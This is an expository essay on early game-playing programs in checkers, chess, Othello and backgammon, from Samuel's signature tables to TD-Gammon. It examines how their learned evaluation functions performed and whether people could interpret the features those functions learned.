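Samuel compared the two methods on the same 27 features, with the program looking only one move ahead unless a jump was pending. He used the formula C = (L − H)/(L + H) again, but now applied it to the program's overall ratings. L is the number of alternatives that the program rated below the book move, and H is the number that it rated equal to or above it. If the program rated six of eight alternatives below the book move, one equal to it and one above it, L would be 6 and H would be 2, so C would be 0.5.

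| Book moves studied | Signature tables | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 4,680 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 106,477 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 183,877 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The polynomial stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, while the tables kept improving until about 175,000. By the end, the polynomial rated 63% of the alternatives below the master's move, and the tables rated 74% below it. On a set of 895 moves, the tables rated the book move above every alternative 38% of the time, and they rated exactly one alternative as high or higher another 26% of the time. Samuel reasoned that a position often has two equally good moves, so he estimated that the program would choose an acceptable move 64% of the time without looking ahead.

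Both methods used the same features, so the tables' advantage did not come from new checkers concepts. The obvious explanation is that the tables captured interactions between features. When Samuel gave the features fewer values or made the groups smaller, the tables did little better than the polynomial, which supports this explanation. But the polynomial may have been a weak baseline, because each of its weights came from one feature alone. Fitting all the weights together could have raised its score above 0.26. The comparison also rests on a single training run of about 10 hours. The treatment of ties probably did not help the tables, because their coarse levels can give equal scores to moves that a weighted sum would separate.

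The program agreed better with masters but still did not play at their level. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, a draft sequel from around 1983, Samuel wrote that his hopes for signature tables "were never realized". Even players below master level had discovered the program's limitations and steered it into positions that it played very badly.

The program also played an opponent whose programmers had built in as much human knowledge of checkers as they could. *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* (Samuel, 1977) describes two games between Samuel's program, essentially as it stood in 1967, and a new one by Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott of Duke University. When time ran out, observers believed that Duke had a possible win in both games, though later analysis suggested that one might be a draw. The match provides little evidence about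 the evaluation functions, because Samuel had cut his program's thinking time from five minutes a move to about 22 seconds, and the outcome of one game seems to have depended on an error in its stored book moves.

### Groups of features as strategies

Checkers masters complained that the program had no lasting plan and treated every position as a new problem. Samuel thought the feature groups might provide a plan. If a group corresponded to something like control of the center, the program could pursue it for several consecutive moves.

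At the start of each turn, the program found the groups with the highest and lowest values for its most plausible move. It then doubled both values, up to the largest allowed, before passing them to the next level of tables, so that the search would favor moves that kept the advantage or repaired the weakness. This was in effect an intervention on the groups. If they had represented strategies, doubling their values should have produced more purposeful play. The results were disappointing, and Samuel set the method aside. He presumed that he had arranged the features badly, which is plausible given how he chose the groups. But the factor of 2 was arbitrary, and the play could also have suffered because doubling gave the later tables inputs unlike those they had learned from.

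Asking experts for better groups or features had not worked either, since they could rarely explain what they knew. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel also suspected that some of their explanations were false. A master who had long forgotten the real reason for a move might remember it by a simpler, wrong one. Samuel proposed asking masters why the rejected moves were bad, partly because they would be less likely to have a stock answer. If he was right, a learned feature that matches an expert's explanation might not match what the expert responds to on the board.

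Checkers programs have since moved away from handwritten lists of features. According to The Checker Maven, a website about the game, the program Kingsrow long relied on features written and tuned by hand, such as back-rank formation, center control and "runaways" (men with an open path to becoming kings). Its newer version replaces them all with a machine-learned evaluation function that requires no knowledge of checkers beyond the basic rules.

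## Piece values, endgame decision trees and Othello patterns

Samuel's signature tables held almost 10,000 learned numbers, many of which had no meaning that a player could state. Chess and Othello programs help to show when this happens. Their learned evaluations range from five numbers to many thousands, but people defined the basic inputs in each case.

### Five piece values

Chess beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth about 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Beal and Smith (1997) had a program learn such values by playing against itself. Smith (1999), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, describes the experiments in detail. The evaluation function counted only material, so it had five weights, one for each type of piece except the king, and all of them started at 1. The program knew the rules of chess but saw no expert games and played no skilled opponents.

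The training method, temporal-difference learning, moves each prediction toward the predictions that follow it in the same game. Samuel's 1959 program did something similar with its own later scores. Here, however, the sequence ends with the actual result of the game, so the scores can't drift into agreeing only with each other. The program first converts its evaluation V into an estimated probability of winning:

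P = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

In one run the pawn's weight settled at 0.60. A side that was two pawns ahead then had V = 1.2 and a 77% chance of winning. At the end of each game, every weight w changes by

Δw = α · Σt (P(t+1) − P(t)) · Σk≤t λ^(t−k) · ∂P(k)/∂w

The step size α is set to 0.05. The number λ, set to 0.95, controls how much credit earlier positions get for a change in the prediction. A position from 20 turns back still gets about 36% as much as the current one. The derivative at the end is P(1 − P) times the side's surplus of that piece.

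Suppose the program has a rook against a knight while all the weights are still 1. V is 0 and P is 0.5. At the next turn its search finds a way to win a pawn, so V becomes 1 and P becomes 0.73. This raises the rook's weight by 0.05 × 0.23 × 0.25, or about 0.003, and lowers the knight's by the same amount. Each change is small, but over thousands of games the side with the rook gains more often than it loses, so the two weights move apart.

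Smith repeated the experiment at six search depths, counted in single moves by either side, with five runs at each depth. He then played 2,000-game matches between the learned values and the traditional ones. These are the average learned values, with the pawn set to 1:

| Search depth | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Score against traditional values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 3.34 | 7.26 | 54% |
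| 2 | 2.75 | 3.52 | 4.84 | 11.04 | 54% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.88 | 8.08 | 60% |
| 4 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 | 59% |
| 5 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 4.06 | 8.11 | 63% |
| 6 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 10.68 | 62% |
| Traditional | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | – |

The learned values put the pieces in the traditional order at every search depth, except that the bishop ranks above the knight instead of level with it. The sizes of the values agree less well. A knight is worth nearly three pawns when the search depth is even but only about two when it is odd, and searching one move deeper can change its value from 1.75 pawns to 2.72. The learned value therefore depends on the search depth as well as the piece. Smith thinks this is probably because the evaluation favours or penalises whichever side is to move when the search stops.

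Small differences in these numbers can also reverse a decision. By the traditional values, two rooks (10) are worth more than a queen (9). At depth 4, the learned values are 11.49 for the queen and 9.94 for the two rooks, so the program would refuse to give up its queen for two rooks, a trade the traditional values favour. The learned averages rate the queen higher at every depth except 5, where the two are practically equal.

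Agreement with the traditional values is good evidence that the training procedure works, since it produced a sensible ranking without a teacher, but weaker evidence that the particular numbers are right. Programs using the learned values won every match, so the departures from tradition seem to have helped. Smith cautions that this applies to a program that considers only material, and that the best piece values might change once the evaluation includes other features.

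The program did not learn the idea of a piece's value on its own, because Smith had already programmed it to count pieces by type. Researchers later found piece values in AlphaZero, which is more surprising because AlphaZero was never given them.

Learned piece values also depend on how well the players play. When Smith had both sides choose their moves at random, 10,000 games produced no useful values. With very shallow searches, learning was slow and erratic. His explanation is that a side that won material could not play well enough to turn it into a win, so the results were weak evidence of what the material was worth.

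KnightCap, a chess program from the same period, used a similar method on a much richer evaluation function. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver report in *KnightCap* that its rating on an internet chess server rose from 1650 to 2150, from the level of an average club player to that of a master, in three days and 308 games. But they had given KnightCap its piece values at the start and set only the other coefficients to zero. The improvement shows that learning the other coefficients helped a great deal, but not that KnightCap rediscovered what a rook is worth or that a player could make sense of the coefficients it learned.

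A program can extend the five-number function by giving each piece a different value on each square. Beal and Smith learned such weights from self-play and displayed them as grey-scale diagrams, which let a person see the weights for a whole board at once. If a program has both a value for the queen and a bonus for each square it can occupy, the split between them is as arbitrary as it was for Samuel's overlapping features. But subtracting an amount from the queen's value and adding it to every square's bonus leaves the pattern of light and dark unchanged, so the pattern is safer to interpret than any single number.

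### Decision trees for endgames

Some chess endgames have so few positions that a computer can list them all with their correct results. King and pawn against king, for instance, has 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. An evaluation function for this endgame needs only two values, won and drawn. A researcher can measure its accuracy exactly by checking it on every position, so the remaining question is whether people can understand it.

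In 1979, J. R. Quinlan described ID3, a program that learns a decision tree from examples. A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. People supply the possible questions, called attributes, and ID3 works out which ones to ask and in what order:

1. It takes a small set of positions whose results it knows.
2. It picks the attribute that best separates wins from non-wins, divides the positions by their answers, and does the same within each group until every group has a single result.
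3. It tries the tree on the remaining positions, adds some of those that the tree gets wrong, and builds a new tree.

ID3 measures how mixed a group is by its entropy,

H = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

where p is the share of wins. Entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a group with only one result. Take the endgame in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, against a king and rook, with White to move. White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 positions, so the entropy is 0.96. One useful question is whether White can safely capture the rook. The answer is yes in 21,391 positions, and White wins all of them. The other positions are still mixed, with an entropy of 0.98, but the average over both groups falls to 0.88. (ID3 makes this calculation on its examples, not on the full list.)

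Sometimes two positions have the same value for every attribute but different results. No decision tree can separate them using those attributes, so a person has to add an attribute or redefine one.

The simplest decision tree in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) covers king and pawn against king when the pawn is on the seventh rank, is not on an edge file, and can't promote without help. White wins if the white king can force its way next to the promotion square, unless Black is in stalemate. The tree checks for stalemate because of three exceptional positions. ID3 needed only three examples to learn this tree, and a beginner could apply it at the board.

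### Michie's demand for readable rules

On larger problems, ID3 could produce trees that a computer ran efficiently but a person could not understand. Michie (1982) compared three ways to carry out a difficult chess classification. The machine-made tree took 0.96 milliseconds and about 2,500 words of memory. A search took 7.67 milliseconds, and a look-up table needed 67,700 words of memory.

Donald Michie, who led machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh, also wanted people to be able to understand such rules. Shapiro, who worked with him, called a rule "brain-compatible" if a person could both understand it and check it by working through an example in their head. The second condition is harder to meet. Michie called the range in which people can cope with a rule the "human window".

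The concern was partly practical, since even a correct rule can cause trouble if the people in charge of it cannot tell when to trust it. Shapiro retells the story of a Dutch steel mill whose productivity fell in 1975 after it installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the programs, so they stood back and intervened too late.

### Splitting the problem into named parts

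Shapiro's answer was structured induction. An expert first divides the problem into named sub-problems and suggests attributes for each. ID3 then learns a small tree for every sub-problem, and each finished tree becomes a single yes-or-no question in the tree above it.

In the endgame with a white pawn on a7 against a rook, White is one move from promoting, so if White fails to win, something must have interfered with the promotion. The sub-problems cover the possible causes: Black threatens mate, the white king stands on the promotion square, the white king is in check, or the rook can attack the king and the new queen together. Shapiro's final version has nine decision trees on four levels, and no tree uses more than seven attributes.

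He also gave ID3 all the basic attributes at once and had it build 50 single trees for the same endgame:

| | Nine structured trees | Single unstructured trees |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 209,718 positions | 100% | 100% |
| Nodes (questions and verdicts) | 108 in total | 95.6 on average |
| Examples needed | 61 | About 175 |
| Attributes to consider together | At most 7 | 36 |

The structured solution has slightly more nodes than the single tree and took more computation to run, but it is easier to read. Each of its trees is a short list of conditions, tested in order until one holds. A person can examine the double-attack tree without thinking about the other eight. The single tree mixes questions about checks, mates and rook moves, so a reader has to keep track of how they combine.

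Splitting the problem helped greatly when examples were scarce, though both methods could reach 100% accuracy with enough of them. Shapiro trained 66 unstructured trees on the 61 examples that had been enough for the structured solution. On average, they classified only 72% of positions correctly, while always answering "won" would have scored 62%. They were also bigger, with about 154 nodes each.

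From these results, Shapiro estimated that the expert's structure supplied 84% of the solution's power to classify positions. He points out, however, that ID3 might have had more trouble choosing among 36 attributes than among seven. A better learning program might have learned more from the same 61 examples, and the structure would then have looked less valuable.

His earlier experiment, on king and pawn against king, gave a similar result. He and the chess expert Timothy Niblett split the endgame into five sub-problems. Their solution, including the top-level tree, had just over 80 nodes and needed about 60 examples, compared with 304 examples for an unstructured tree. The tree for whether the pawn can run to promotion needed 17 nodes to be perfectly accurate. Without its two attributes for special cases, it had 13 nodes and was still right 99.998% of the time. A player might well prefer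 the shorter rule and learn the exceptions separately.

### Reports and tests of readability

Shapiro and two graduate students, none of them strong players, built the first version for the pawn on a7 in about four weeks. It misclassified 1,918 positions, or 0.9%. Danny Kopec, a US national master and former Scottish champion, then supplied positions chosen to make the rules fail. Over another six weeks, his examples helped reduce the errors to 227, then 69, then 15. The full list of correct results became available only after that. Shapiro corrected the last 15 errors in under two hours, while errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about 20 times as long.

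To find the faults, Shapiro had the program print each question and answer as it worked through a position. If it reached the wrong verdict, he could follow the steps to the faulty answer. This is good evidence that the people who built the trees could read them well enough to repair them. The complete list of results must have helped too, because Shapiro could use it to find exactly which positions to look at.

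There is less evidence about other readers. Kopec, a chess master, compared three written explanations of the verdict on a single position. He preferred the shortest, which left out every test that had not affected the result, and thought it would be adequate for an expert. Shapiro used his own judgment to rate how understandable the trees produced by his methods were. He rated unstructured trees learned from a complete list of positions as poor, structured trees learned that way as good, and structured trees learned from an expert's examples as excellent.

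He concluded that an English version of the trees could be useful for teaching. One could test this by having some players study the text and others only examples, then comparing how well they classify new positions. Shapiro's own experience is encouraging, since he began with no knowledge of this endgame and ended up discussing it with Kopec on equal terms. But he had spent weeks writing and debugging the attributes, so he may have learned more from building the trees than from reading them.

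The trees also had faults that their perfect accuracy concealed. Kopec and the other experts had supplied a checkmate attribute, but ID3 left it out because other attributes were enough to classify the positions correctly. In one position where White is checkmated, the tree gave the result as "not won" because the white king stood on a8. The result was correct, but the explanation would have baffled a student. Another tree tests whether White can capture the rook, which looks important but never affects the result, because the top-level tree has already dealt with every position where White can.

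A decision tree can be easy to follow even when its attributes are hard to understand. An attribute with a simple description, such as whether the rook can safely attack a mating square, could take 41 statements of program code. For king and pawn against king, the programmers often changed an attribute's definition to fix a single wrong result. Shapiro admits that these attributes became cumbersome and opaque, although the trees that used them remained simple lists. In the later experiment, he turned one 55-line attribute into a sub-problem with its own tree. The code grew to 61 lines, but he found it easier to understand.

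### Logistello's pattern tables

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. The player with more discs at the end wins. A disc in a corner can never change color, so corners are valuable.

Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. Buro, in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, explains that its evaluation function is a weighted sum of combinations of simple yes-or-no features. It has the form

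V(s) = g(w1·c1(s) + w2·c2(s) + ... + wn·cn(s))

Each c is 1 if its whole combination is present and 0 otherwise. The function g always increases with the sum, so it doesn't affect which of two positions the program prefers.

Logistello stores most of this sum in tables of patterns. According to the notes that Buro (2002) published with the source code, the patterns include every full row and column, and each pattern has different tables for different stages of the game. A square can be empty, black or white, so a row of eight squares has 3^8 = 6,561 possible arrangements, each with its own table entry.

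To look up a row, the program can treat it as a number in base 3, with 0 for empty, 1 for black and 2 for white. Suppose that the top row, from a1 to h1, reads black, black, white, white, white, empty, empty, empty. Counting from the left, its index is

1·1 + 1·3 + 2·9 + 2·27 + 2·81 = 238

If entry 238 holds +0.4, the program adds 0.4 to Black's evaluation. Black can now play on f1 and capture the three white discs, which makes the first six squares black and the index

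1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364

If entry 364 holds +2.1, the top row now contributes 1.7 more than before. (The entries and their numbering are invented.) The move also changes the colors in columns c, d, e and f, so the program needs new values for those four columns and for any diagonals through the changed squares. It then adds up all the values, without passing them through further tables as Samuel's program did with its signature tables, so a reader can always state the exact effect of one entry on the sum.

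Like Samuel's signature tables, a row table can allow for interactions. For example, players are wary of taking a square next to an empty corner, because it may let the opponent take the corner. Once they hold the corner, the same square is safe. The row table has separate entries for the two cases.

The board's 16 rows and columns fall into four kinds by their distance from the edge, and one table for each kind makes 26,244 entries in total. If mirror-image arrangements share a value, that leaves 13,284 different weights for each stage of the game, before counting diagonals or any other pattern. That is too many to set by hand, so Buro fitted the weights by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error on the training positions. In his notes, he mentions 17 million such positions.

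Least squares fits all the weights together, so it can allow for overlap between patterns, which Samuel's separate correlations could not. But some weights remain undetermined, as they did for Samuel's mobility features. For example, the square c1 belongs to both the top row and column c. If the two lines use separate tables, adding 0.5 to every top-row entry in which c1 is black and subtracting 0.5 from every column-c entry in which c1 is black doesn't change the evaluation of any position.

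Other questions, such as how much better it is for Black if a1 is black instead of white, have definite answers, but too many of them. For the top row alone, a reader would have to compare 3^7 = 2,187 pairs of entries, one for each arrangement of the other seven squares. Averaging the differences might give a fair idea of what a corner is worth, but it would discard the dependence on neighboring discs that patterns were meant to capture.

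Buro's method also went some way toward Samuel's goal of a program that builds its own features. Buro's *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions* presents a procedure that searches for new combinations of simple features, so the programmer has to supply only the simple features and a framework. A person can describe any combination it finds by listing its parts, such as "a1 is black and b1 is white and c1 is empty". However, a combination's contribution to good play doesn't show whether it corresponds to anything Othello players think about.

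The 6–0 result shows that Logistello was a very strong program, but not how much of its strength came from the pattern weights, because it also used the selective search method ProbCut and an opening book. The match provides no evidence about whether a person could learn Othello strategy from the tables.

### Size and structure

More weights generally make an evaluation harder to read, but the number of weights or rules alone is a poor guide to readability. In 1977, Don Beal wrote a program that classified king and pawn against king with 48 rules, which Shapiro describes as correct, very fast and completely opaque. Shapiro's own solution to a harder endgame has 108 nodes and is much easier to follow. The same solution can also take several forms, as in Gaines (1995), which presents one for rook against knight as a decision tree, as a list of rules and as rules with exceptions.

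The intermediate results seem to matter more than the layout. Shapiro's trees are laid out roughly like Samuel's signature tables, but an expert can look at a position and decide whether an intermediate result such as "Black can delay promotion by a double attack" is true, and so check that part of the solution separately. Samuel's lower tables did not produce statements that an expert could check this way.

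Logistello has a simpler structure than either, since it only adds up weights from its tables. This makes any single evaluation easy to trace, and if there were only five weights, a reader could understand the whole function that way. But there are thousands, so a complete description of how Logistello judges an Othello position is about as long as the tables themselves. A shorter description would have to group the entries under ideas that a player could use, and the fitting procedure does not produce those ideas.

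## Backgammon programs from Berliner to TD-Gammon

Between 1979 and 1992, backgammon programs went from a fully handwritten evaluation function to a network that received only the locations of the pieces and had to learn everything else in its hidden units. This went further than in Othello, where people still defined each pattern before training set its weight.

Two backgammon players each move 15 men in opposite directions along 24 locations, according to the roll of two dice. The first to take all their men off the board wins. Two or more men on one location make a "point", where the opponent can't land. A single man is a "blot". If the opponent lands on it, it goes to the bar in the middle of the board and must start again from the far end.

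Backgammon has 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the positions by about 400. Programs therefore depended much more on evaluation than on search. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University chose the game in 1974 for this reason. In chess, he could not easily separate the quality of an evaluation from the effects of the search.

### BKG and weights that depend on the position

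Berliner's program BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match in July 1979. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980), Berliner judged Villa to be clearly the better player, and estimated that a good intermediate player would win so short a match against a world-class opponent about one time in three.

BKG's evaluation function has the form

V = A1·F1 + A2·F2 + ... + An·Fn

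Each F is a handwritten function of the position. One measures how well a side's points block the opponent. The program finds the location from which an enemy man would have the most trouble escaping and measures the difficulty. Berliner had to experiment a good deal before such a number matched what players mean by a blockade.

The A's replace fixed weights. Most are what Berliner called application coefficients, which change slowly during a game. In chess, for example, a central king is a liability in the middlegame and an asset in the endgame, so a fixed weight is an average that is wrong in both. A coefficient that measures progress toward the endgame can change the king's value gradually. Berliner found that about six such coefficients were enough for dozens of features.

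Berliner insisted that a program's evaluation change gradually, because the program will exploit any sudden jump. For example, a chess program's king may be well placed by middlegame standards but not by endgame standards. If one more exchange would turn the position into an endgame by the program's definition, the program will avoid the exchange, even if this makes its position worse. Berliner called this the blemish effect, and he suspected that it had held back Samuel's checkers program, whose signature tables reduced each feature to a few values.

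BKG improved a great deal after Berliner adopted the method. An older version had solved 45% of the problems in a textbook, even though he had tuned it on those problems. A newer version solved 66% without that tuning. It also contained 15–20% more information about backgammon, but Berliner considered that far too little to explain the gain.

For any single position the coefficients A are numbers, so a person can read BKG's evaluation as an ordinary weighted sum. To understand why a feature counts for more in one position than in another, the reader also has to look at the coefficients, which have names like the features do.

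### QBKG and comments on moves

*The QBKG System* (Berliner and Ackley, 1982) describes a program that used its own evaluation to comment on moves. QBKG arranged its named quantities in a hierarchy, compared two moves on them and turned the differences into sentences. No part of the evaluation was learned, so nobody had to guess what a quantity stood for, although a list of named quantities does not by itself explain a move.

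Take two possible moves, X and Y, with these invented contributions to the evaluation:

| Group | Quantity | Move X | Move Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Risk of being hit | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Blocking | Strength of the blockade | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Blocking | Men ready to extend it | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Race | Lead in the race | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Total | | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.3 |

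A good comment might be "X builds a much stronger blockade but runs a greater risk of being hit." To produce it, a program has to leave out the race, which contributes 0.6 to both moves and so doesn't affect the choice. It has to combine the two blocking quantities, because a player would think of them together. It also needs a rule for when a difference is large enough to mention and when to call it "much". The evaluation has no such rule, since choosing a move requires only the total.

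Changing coefficients add a complication. If a term is A·F, its difference between two moves is exactly

(average A)·(change in F) + (average F)·(change in A)

The first part comes from the move changing the feature, and the second from the move changing how much the feature matters. A player would describe the two changes in different words. Berliner sometimes kept a coefficient fixed at its value before the move, which removes the second part.

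### A network trained on an expert's scores

Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989), in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained neural networks to score moves. Tesauro, a strong player, rated moves in 3,202 positions from −100 to +100, leaving most of the weaker or less interesting moves unscored. The networks received the board position before and after each move, along with eight hand-coded features, including each side's distance from finishing, the strength of the blockade and the chance that a blot would be hit.

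To find out what mattered, they removed one ingredient at a time and played the resulting networks against Gammontool, a commercial program of intermediate strength:

| Network | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Best version, with two hidden layers | 59% |
| No hidden units | 50% |
| No random noise in training | 45% |
| No handwritten features | 41% |

These figures are uncertain by two or three percentage points. Removing the handwritten features hurt performance the most. That network still had 36 hidden units that could have learned replacements, but with this training data it evidently did not learn good enough ones.

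Tesauro and Sejnowski also printed a diagram of the weights in one network. Each weight appears as a square, white if positive and black if negative, and larger squares represent larger weights. Each row stands for a location on the board, and each column for a kind of information, such as "this move makes a point here". The column for making points has large white squares, while the weights for breaking up points are mostly negative. Moves that leave blots exposed also get negative weights.

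The network had a separate weight for each location and no information about which locations were neighbours, so the agreement within a column came from training. But the columns came from people, who had chosen "making a point" and "breaking a point" as inputs. More importantly, the network had no hidden units, so the diagram only shows the weights in a weighted sum of the inputs.

They called analyzing a network's weights "an exceedingly difficult problem" in general, and wrote that much of the knowledge in their networks remained inaccessible. They wanted to extract new features from the hidden units, but methods for doing so had barely begun to appear.

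An early network tended to pile men onto a point that it already held. Tesauro and Sejnowski noticed that a single input switched on both when a move made a new point and when it changed the number of men on an existing one. New points are valuable, so the input had acquired a large positive weight, which also raised the scores of moves that piled up men needlessly. The habit disappeared after they gave the two cases separate inputs and retrained the network. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because the change had the effect their explanation predicted.

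Experts can easily credit a network with too much. In one position, the network left two blots, and the opponent needed a 4 to hit either one. Experts call it duplication when a player arranges the board so that the opponent needs the same number for two purposes. The move was the best available, and neither researcher had thought of it. But they suspected that the network was only keeping the total chance of a hit low, and its large negative weights on that feature supported this explanation. A test could use positions where the opponent needs a 4 both to hit a blot and to make a valuable point. A player who understood duplication would see an advantage there that a low chance of being hit does not account for.

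### TD-Gammon's raw input and self-play

Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, combined handwritten features with training on expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then tried training a network without handwritten features or expert games. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), Tesauro reports that he did not expect this to work and thought it would be useful only as a baseline for more sensible methods.

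The network had 198 inputs. Of these, 192 recorded the men on the board, with four inputs for each colour at each point. Three of the four showed whether there were exactly one, two or three men, and the fourth showed how many there were beyond three. The other six inputs recorded the men on the bar, the men already off the board and whose turn it was. One hidden layer of up to 40 units connected the inputs to the output. In the simplest version, the output P was White's estimated chance of winning.

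The program played both sides, choosing the move with the highest P on White's turn and the lowest P on Black's. It learned by the temporal-difference rule that Smith later used for chess piece values, with a step size of 0.1. λ was 0.7, so a position five turns back received about 17% as much of each correction as the current one.

With hidden units, the rule also has to work out how much a weight deep inside the network affected P. Tesauro's hidden units and output both use the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the weight aji from input i to hidden unit j, the derivative is

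∂P/∂aji = P(1 − P) · cj · hj(1 − hj) · xi

Here cj is the weight from the hidden unit to the output, hj is the unit's activation and xi is the input. If P and hj are both 0.5, cj is 2 and xi is 1, the derivative is 0.125. A rise of 0.10 in the next prediction would then add 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.125, or 0.00125, to the weight. The hidden units start with different random weights, so they get different corrections. Over many games they come to respond to different aspects of the board, but nothing in the formula favours aspects that people have names for.

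At first the games were almost random and could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. The network learned anyway:

| Program | Input | Training | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play network, 40 hidden units | Raw board | 200,000 games | 66.2% |
| Best expert-trained network | Raw board | Over 15,000 positions with expert choices | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon | Raw board and handwritten features | Expert games | 65% |

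Tesauro estimated that human beginners would win about 40% of games against Gammontool, good intermediate players 60% and experts 75%. The two networks' scores come from 10,000 games each and should be accurate to within a percentage point. The self-play network beat the expert-trained one 55% to 45% in direct play.

The self-play network played better, but the expert-trained networks agreed with the expert more often on a test of 500 positions. The self-play network had developed a different style, with more running and tactical fighting and less patient blocking. Agreement with the expert was therefore a poor guide to playing strength, and someone looking for the expert's concepts inside the self-play network might not have found them.

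### Two hidden units

Tesauro published a weight diagram for two of the 40 hidden units. Both raise the estimate of Black's chances. He interpreted them from these weights:

| Unit | Weights that Tesauro pointed out | His reading |
|---|---|---|
| First | Negative weights on Black's blots and points, increasing steadily along the board; negative on White men already off; positive on Black men already off | Black's lead in the race |
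| Second | Strongly positive on points in Black's home board and on White men on the bar; positive on White blots; negative on White points in Black's home board | Black's chance of a successful attack |

The interpretation of the first unit depends on Black's pip count, the total number of steps Black's men must move to leave the board. A man on location 10 adds 10 to the count, and one on location 20 adds 20. The side with the lower count leads the race. Negative weights that grow in proportion to distance would make the unit track Black's pip count.

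If the unit measures a lead, the weight on "exactly two men" at location 10 should be about twice the weight on "exactly one man" there, because two men at that location are 20 steps from home and one is 10. But a lead depends on both sides, and the only White men that Tesauro mentions for this unit are those already off the board. The unit might measure Black's own progress, with White's progress recorded elsewhere in the network.

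Even if the label is right, such a unit would seldom help Black choose a move. When Black rolls a 6 and a 3, every way of playing the full roll moves the men nine steps in total and so lowers Black's pip count by nine, except when Black is taking men off at the end of the game. The unit could make the estimate of Black's chances much more accurate and still give nearly the same value for all of Black's options. It would be more useful on White's turn, since hitting a blot sends a Black man back and raises Black's count.

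These networks were much better at choosing moves than at estimating the chance of winning. Their estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points, while the best move was usually better than the alternatives by a point or less. The errors mostly cancelled because positions that follow from the same roll are similar. Tesauro gives an example in which two moves really win 84.6% and 84.0% of the time. A network that estimates 84.2% and 84.3% is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 71.9% and 62.1% is far off but picks the right one. Here too, a reading that matches a network's estimates with a high r² can explain less of its choice of moves than that figure suggests.

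The network was poor at pure races, in which the two sides have passed each other and can no longer hit or block. It found the expert's move in only about 65% of the racing test positions, far fewer than networks trained only on races. Having a unit that looks like a race detector did not make the network good at racing, though this doesn't refute the racing label, because playing races well takes more than knowing the pip count. The weakness didn't show in the games against Gammontool, because Gammontool's own method took over for both sides once a race began.

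The second unit's weights fit an attack well. A White man on the bar has to re-enter in Black's home board, and each point Black holds there blocks one number on the dice. A single man fails to enter on 9 of the 36 rolls (25%) if Black holds three of the six points, and on 25 rolls (69%) if Black holds five. A White point there gives the man a safe place to land, which explains the negative weight.

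A hidden unit can also make these conditions reinforce one another. As an invented example, suppose that the weighted sum inside the unit is −4 in a quiet position, and that a strong home board and a White man on the bar each add 2. The activation is then 0.02 with neither condition, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. Together they raise it by 0.48, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. Tesauro does not report where on the activation curve the unit usually operated, so the real unit may have combined the conditions more weakly.

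The unit labelled "attack" could also be described as "White is in danger of losing a gammon". A player wins a gammon, worth double, by finishing before the opponent has taken off a single man. A strong home board and White men on the bar make a gammon more likely, so this description also fits the weights, and the unit also raises the estimate of Black's chance of winning one. To choose between the two labels, one could look at positions in which Black has a strong attack but White has already taken a man off, so that a gammon is impossible. If the unit stayed highly active there, "attack" would be the better description.

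### The claim that the network discovered features

In 1986 Peter Frey, who worked on learning programs for Othello, remarked that Samuel had been disappointed not to find a mechanical way to define features, and that nobody had found a practical one in the more than 25 years since. Tesauro quotes this remark in his conference paper, also called *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, and claims that the self-play network had "apparently solved" the problem.

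Tesauro was more cautious in the longer journal article than in the conference paper. He wrote that the hidden units had apparently discovered useful features, but didn't claim that the problem was solved. This probably wasn't a later change of mind, because the conference paper contains newer results. He was also cautious three years later in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), where he wrote that the weights roughly corresponded to what a programmer might call useful features, and that the networks "appeared to be capable of" discovering them.

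There is good evidence that the hidden units were useful. Performance generally improved as Tesauro added more of them, and the raw-board network split 10,000 games evenly with Neurogammon, which had handwritten features. By that standard, training made up for the missing features, which it had not done for the earlier expert-trained network.

Tesauro found that during the first few thousand games the network learned simple rules such as "blots are bad" and "points are good", which a weighted sum of the raw inputs can express without hidden units. Rules that depended on context came later. For instance, a point on location 7 is valuable early on as a block and a landing place, but a burden once the player's other men are home. Berliner would have written an application coefficient for this. In the network, some combination of hidden units has to represent it, and Tesauro did not show which.

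The two labels are harder to defend as discoveries. Tesauro chose these two units from 40, and wrote that a knowledgeable player could interpret *some* of the structure in the weights. He does not report how many of the other 38 were interpretable, whether other players gave the same labels, or whether a network with a different random start produced similar units. He also reports no experiment that changed a unit's activation and observed the effect.

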